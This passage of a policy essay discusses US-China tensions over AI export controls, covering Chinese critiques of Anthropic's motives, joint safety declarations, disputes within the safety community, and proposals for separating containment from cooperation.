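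| Xiao | Misuse by small groups, and accidents that look like attacks | No firm date | Both governments, enough to negotiate | China | Each country keeps its own AI and they manage the risks together |
| Ding, in ChinAI | Surveillance, among others | A decade or more before it shifts national power | Doubts that a large American lead is safer | United States | No firm choice, but less reason to exclude China |

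These are tendencies, and seven cases are too few to show which column matters most. Where researchers work clearly doesn't decide their answer, since the MIRI team works in the United States but would let Chinese inspectors block an American training run. Only one row describes someone who works in China, though, and such people are about as rare in the English-language debate.

### Chinese scholars on American motives

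Chinese critics of the controls often accept that AI is dangerous but question who benefits from the proposed remedy. In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui argue that the safety proposals in the June essay where Amodei proposed his coalition closely fit Anthropic's interests. In their view, warning about catastrophe helps the company appeal to investors as a responsible choice, and compulsory testing would require little change from Anthropic, which already tests its models, but would burden smaller rivals.

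Amodei's testing rule would apply only above a compute threshold that few start-ups and hardly any universities reach, which weakens the point about rivals. Commercial interest also doesn't explain everything Anthropic does. Chhabra says that in September 2025 it became the only frontier company to refuse customers anywhere in the world whose majority owners are based in China or other restricted regions, a policy that loses it sales.

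Yao Xu and Guo Borui make a better argument about weapons. Amodei wants the United States to ban fully autonomous weapons at home but not abroad. Yao and Guo write that if the purpose were humanity's long-term safety, the limit "would logically need to apply to all security contexts globally." Amodei could answer that the domestic ban guards against tyranny and that democracies need such weapons against foreign armies. That position is coherent, but it is a case for one side's security, and a reader in Shanghai has no reason to think it protects everyone.

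Xiao, in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, makes the broader complaint that American companies are becoming "gatekeepers of frontier AI capabilities" and that access increasingly depends on security arguments. Developing countries have the fewest options. They must either join an American or Chinese system on its owner's terms or spend years building their own. Xiao wants to prevent "security narratives from becoming tools of exclusion." A supporter of controls would reply that controls are meant to exclude dangerous users, so the two sides disagree about whether a whole country can count as one.

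Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, criticizes both governments. Washington's position is contradictory because it seeks talks on shared risks while treating China's AI development as a threat in itself. Beijing asks for substantive technical talks but hasn't publicly said what it wants from them.

Writers closer to the state are harsher. In *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, published in Science and Technology Daily, Liang and Hu (2026) called the company's 2028 paper "inexplicably ill-timed" because it advised tougher measures in the same month that Trump visited Beijing. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, asked how a company convinced it was saving humanity had come to stand for "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony." The surveillance charge had some basis. ChinaTalk's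 *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* describes how Chinese commentators seized on Anthropic's claim that it could identify individual researchers at Chinese laboratories from records of their queries.

But ordinary coverage is much friendlier. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) examined 61 Chinese sources on four Western works: Aschenbrenner's essay, *Superintelligence Strategy*, the scenario *AI 2027*, and Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. Of these, 85% took no position on the work they described. One popular account called Amodei "gentle and elegant," although he is among the best-known supporters of chip controls against China.

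One reason may be that many readers never saw that part. Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, a main theme of all four works. For Amodei's essay, the figure was 18%. A financial news site published a nearly complete translation of it but left out the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. The study attributes such cuts mostly to self-censorship and editors' choices, since the originals are freely available in China. As a result, Chinese readers see the shared goal but not the choice of who should control frontier AI, a choice that American researchers sometimes forget they have made.

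### What researchers from both countries have signed

Chinese and American scientists have backed the same warnings about AI for several years. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes that Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed both the open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk. In April 2026, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke at a meeting that Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill. Tsinghua University's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) describes the event as a joint warning.

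The most regular effort is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which has met five times since October 2023. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists the university's Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the latest signatories, along with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories warned that within a year people with minimal technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states can manage now. They asked governments to recognise the spread of these abilities as a common threat, strengthen safeguards on frontier models and protect critical infrastructure.

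The signatories agree that proliferation is dangerous. But as Tsinghua describes it, the declaration is about keeping dangerous abilities from non-state groups, and it doesn't list which states may have frontier AI. That is probably why people from both countries could sign it. The agreement is real and covers a near-term danger, but it doesn't show that the Chinese signatories accept the chip controls or that the American signatories would give them up.

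The signatories also cannot commit their governments. An interviewer for The Wire China asked whether Chinese AI leaders who care about safety have any say in policy, and then whether American ones do, given how the Pentagon had treated Anthropic. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Beijing backs China's network of safety institutions mainly to take part in global discussions, while its immediate priority at home is growth.

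### Doubts about motives inside the safety community

Anthropic's position on China also divides people who share its fears. Some regard support for export controls as joining an arms race, while others see the controls as an ordinary precaution against a rival. In one online discussion, a critic wondered whether the company was partly responsible for a faster race, because Amodei had promoted an alliance of democracies and praised Aschenbrenner's essay. The critic also asked what Anthropic would do if it raced ahead and then found that it couldn't safely go further, since an agreement with China would probably be harder to reach by then.

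At least one prominent researcher has left Anthropic over the dispute. asiabits' *Chinese AI star leaves Anthropic over China rhetoric* reports that the physicist Yao Shunyu moved to Google DeepMind after less than a year, citing Anthropic's description of China as an "adversarial nation" and its ban on Chinese-owned customers. This is a single case, but similar departures are likely because the field recruits heavily from China.

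Ding suspects that money keeps other critics quiet. He writes in ChinAI that many of the people best placed to criticise Anthropic's paper now work for the company or hope to. He doesn't say how many, and people may also join a company because they already agree with it. Still, several former Biden officials who shaped AI policy have moved to Anthropic, so the same small group has designed the controls, defended them and worked for a company that wants them tightened.

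Supporters of the controls outside the safety community have other reasons. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* distinguishes researchers who care about existential risk from China hawks, who see China as an enemy or an unethical state, and protectionists, who want to shield American business. American Compass, an economic-nationalist group, has published a framework for "America-First" chip controls. In its May 2026 poll of 1,000 Americans, 59% judged the opening of markets between the United States and China mostly positive, which suggests that the public is less nationalist than the group.

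Such allies supply votes that safety researchers lack, but they respond to different events. In November, Nvidia's chief executive briefly lost his job over a personal scandal. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, observed that the scandal changed none of the arguments about export policy but expected it to lead to tighter controls. Many safety researchers wanted this policy, but they got it for reasons unrelated to safety.

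The same allies may oppose everything else safety researchers want. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used the story of a race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. In an essay against AI safety rules, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance." A safety researcher who repeats that story to win support for chip controls makes it harder to argue for slowing American companies. The alliance would also break if Beijing offered a good agreement, because someone who wants the controls for safety could trade chips for inspections, while a protectionist would want to keep the restrictions whatever China signed.

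### Keeping the two kinds of work apart

*Export Controls Are AI Safety* proposes a division of labour. The American government and think tanks such as RAND would work to contain China, while bodies such as METR, an American group that tests AI models, and Concordia AI would work with Chinese researchers. A Chinese scientist may distrust the first group and still form ties with the second. The essay says that cooperation on safety frameworks has had some success with the controls in force. It also argues that it is condescending to assume Chinese companies would take no precautions without Western help.

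The official talks have also been fairly resilient. In July 2026 the American government accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 and threatened sanctions. Reuters' *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026) quoted an analyst who thought retaliation could "scuttle" the AI dialogue and the September summit, but both survived.

But the division is less clear than the essay suggests. RAND has also written about how to engage China on AI security, so a Chinese guest at one of its workshops can't be sure which kind of work is under way. Separate organisations would raise the same doubt if they had the same donors or if staff moved between them. Sanctions also affect institutions that never chose a side. According to CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance*, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, cited American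 sanctions when it refused papers from certain Chinese scholars in 2026 and barred them from reviewing. China's main science association and several other bodies then stayed away.

Too much separation would also make the controls worse. The essay advises people who design them to live in China for as long as they can, and to listen more than they speak. This is good advice, but strict separation would prevent that contact, and someone known for work on chip restrictions may not be welcome in China. A more workable rule is that each meeting has one declared purpose and no one uses what they hear at a safety workshop to draft restrictions.

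Xiao would hold such meetings online or in third countries, because Chinese and American researchers now have few chances to meet. Participants need to know that they won't lose a visa or get their employer into trouble by attending. Xiao also asks governments not to announce new sanctions just before official talks. Washington came close to doing this in November, when its new chip rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met.

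### Saying who should have it

The other remedy is for supporters of controls to state openly which countries they want to have frontier AI, and why. Chinese colleagues mostly know this already, since Amodei's essays are online and Chinese scholars have written detailed replies to them, which weakens the usual objection that candour would offend them. Vagueness mainly misleads American researchers, who can then believe that they have asked for nothing political.

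A useful statement would also include what would change the speaker's mind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing won't accept an agreement that leaves it permanently second, and that Washington should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. Chinese readers may dislike the threat, but they can see its purpose and what would end it. A researcher who says "I support the controls until both countries admit inspectors" gives a colleague in Beijing a condition for ending the controls that a protectionist couldn't truthfully offer.

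More exact language would help too. In 2023 an AI safety researcher complained to the Center for AI Safety that its newsletter described "China" as smuggling chips, buying chips just under the legal limit and investing in its own industry. Smugglers, private companies and ministries did those things without sharing a single plan. Writing as if they shared one makes it easier to treat a graduate student in Shanghai as part of a hostile project.

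Candour won't make people who rank dangers differently agree, so it also helps to find work that is useful whichever states have frontier AI. Scher and colleagues propose that, before any treaty, governments start tracking AI chips, set up hotlines between American and Chinese officials, and share the locations of large data centres. Hotlines are the easiest of these to cooperate on. Chip tracking is harder, because the tools that would let inspectors verify a treaty would also help Washington find smuggled chips. Ding warns in ChinAI that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, particularly if verification comes to depend on the chips themselves. Methods that read a data centre's power meter should be easier to develop together, because they mostly help inspectors whom a country has already let in.
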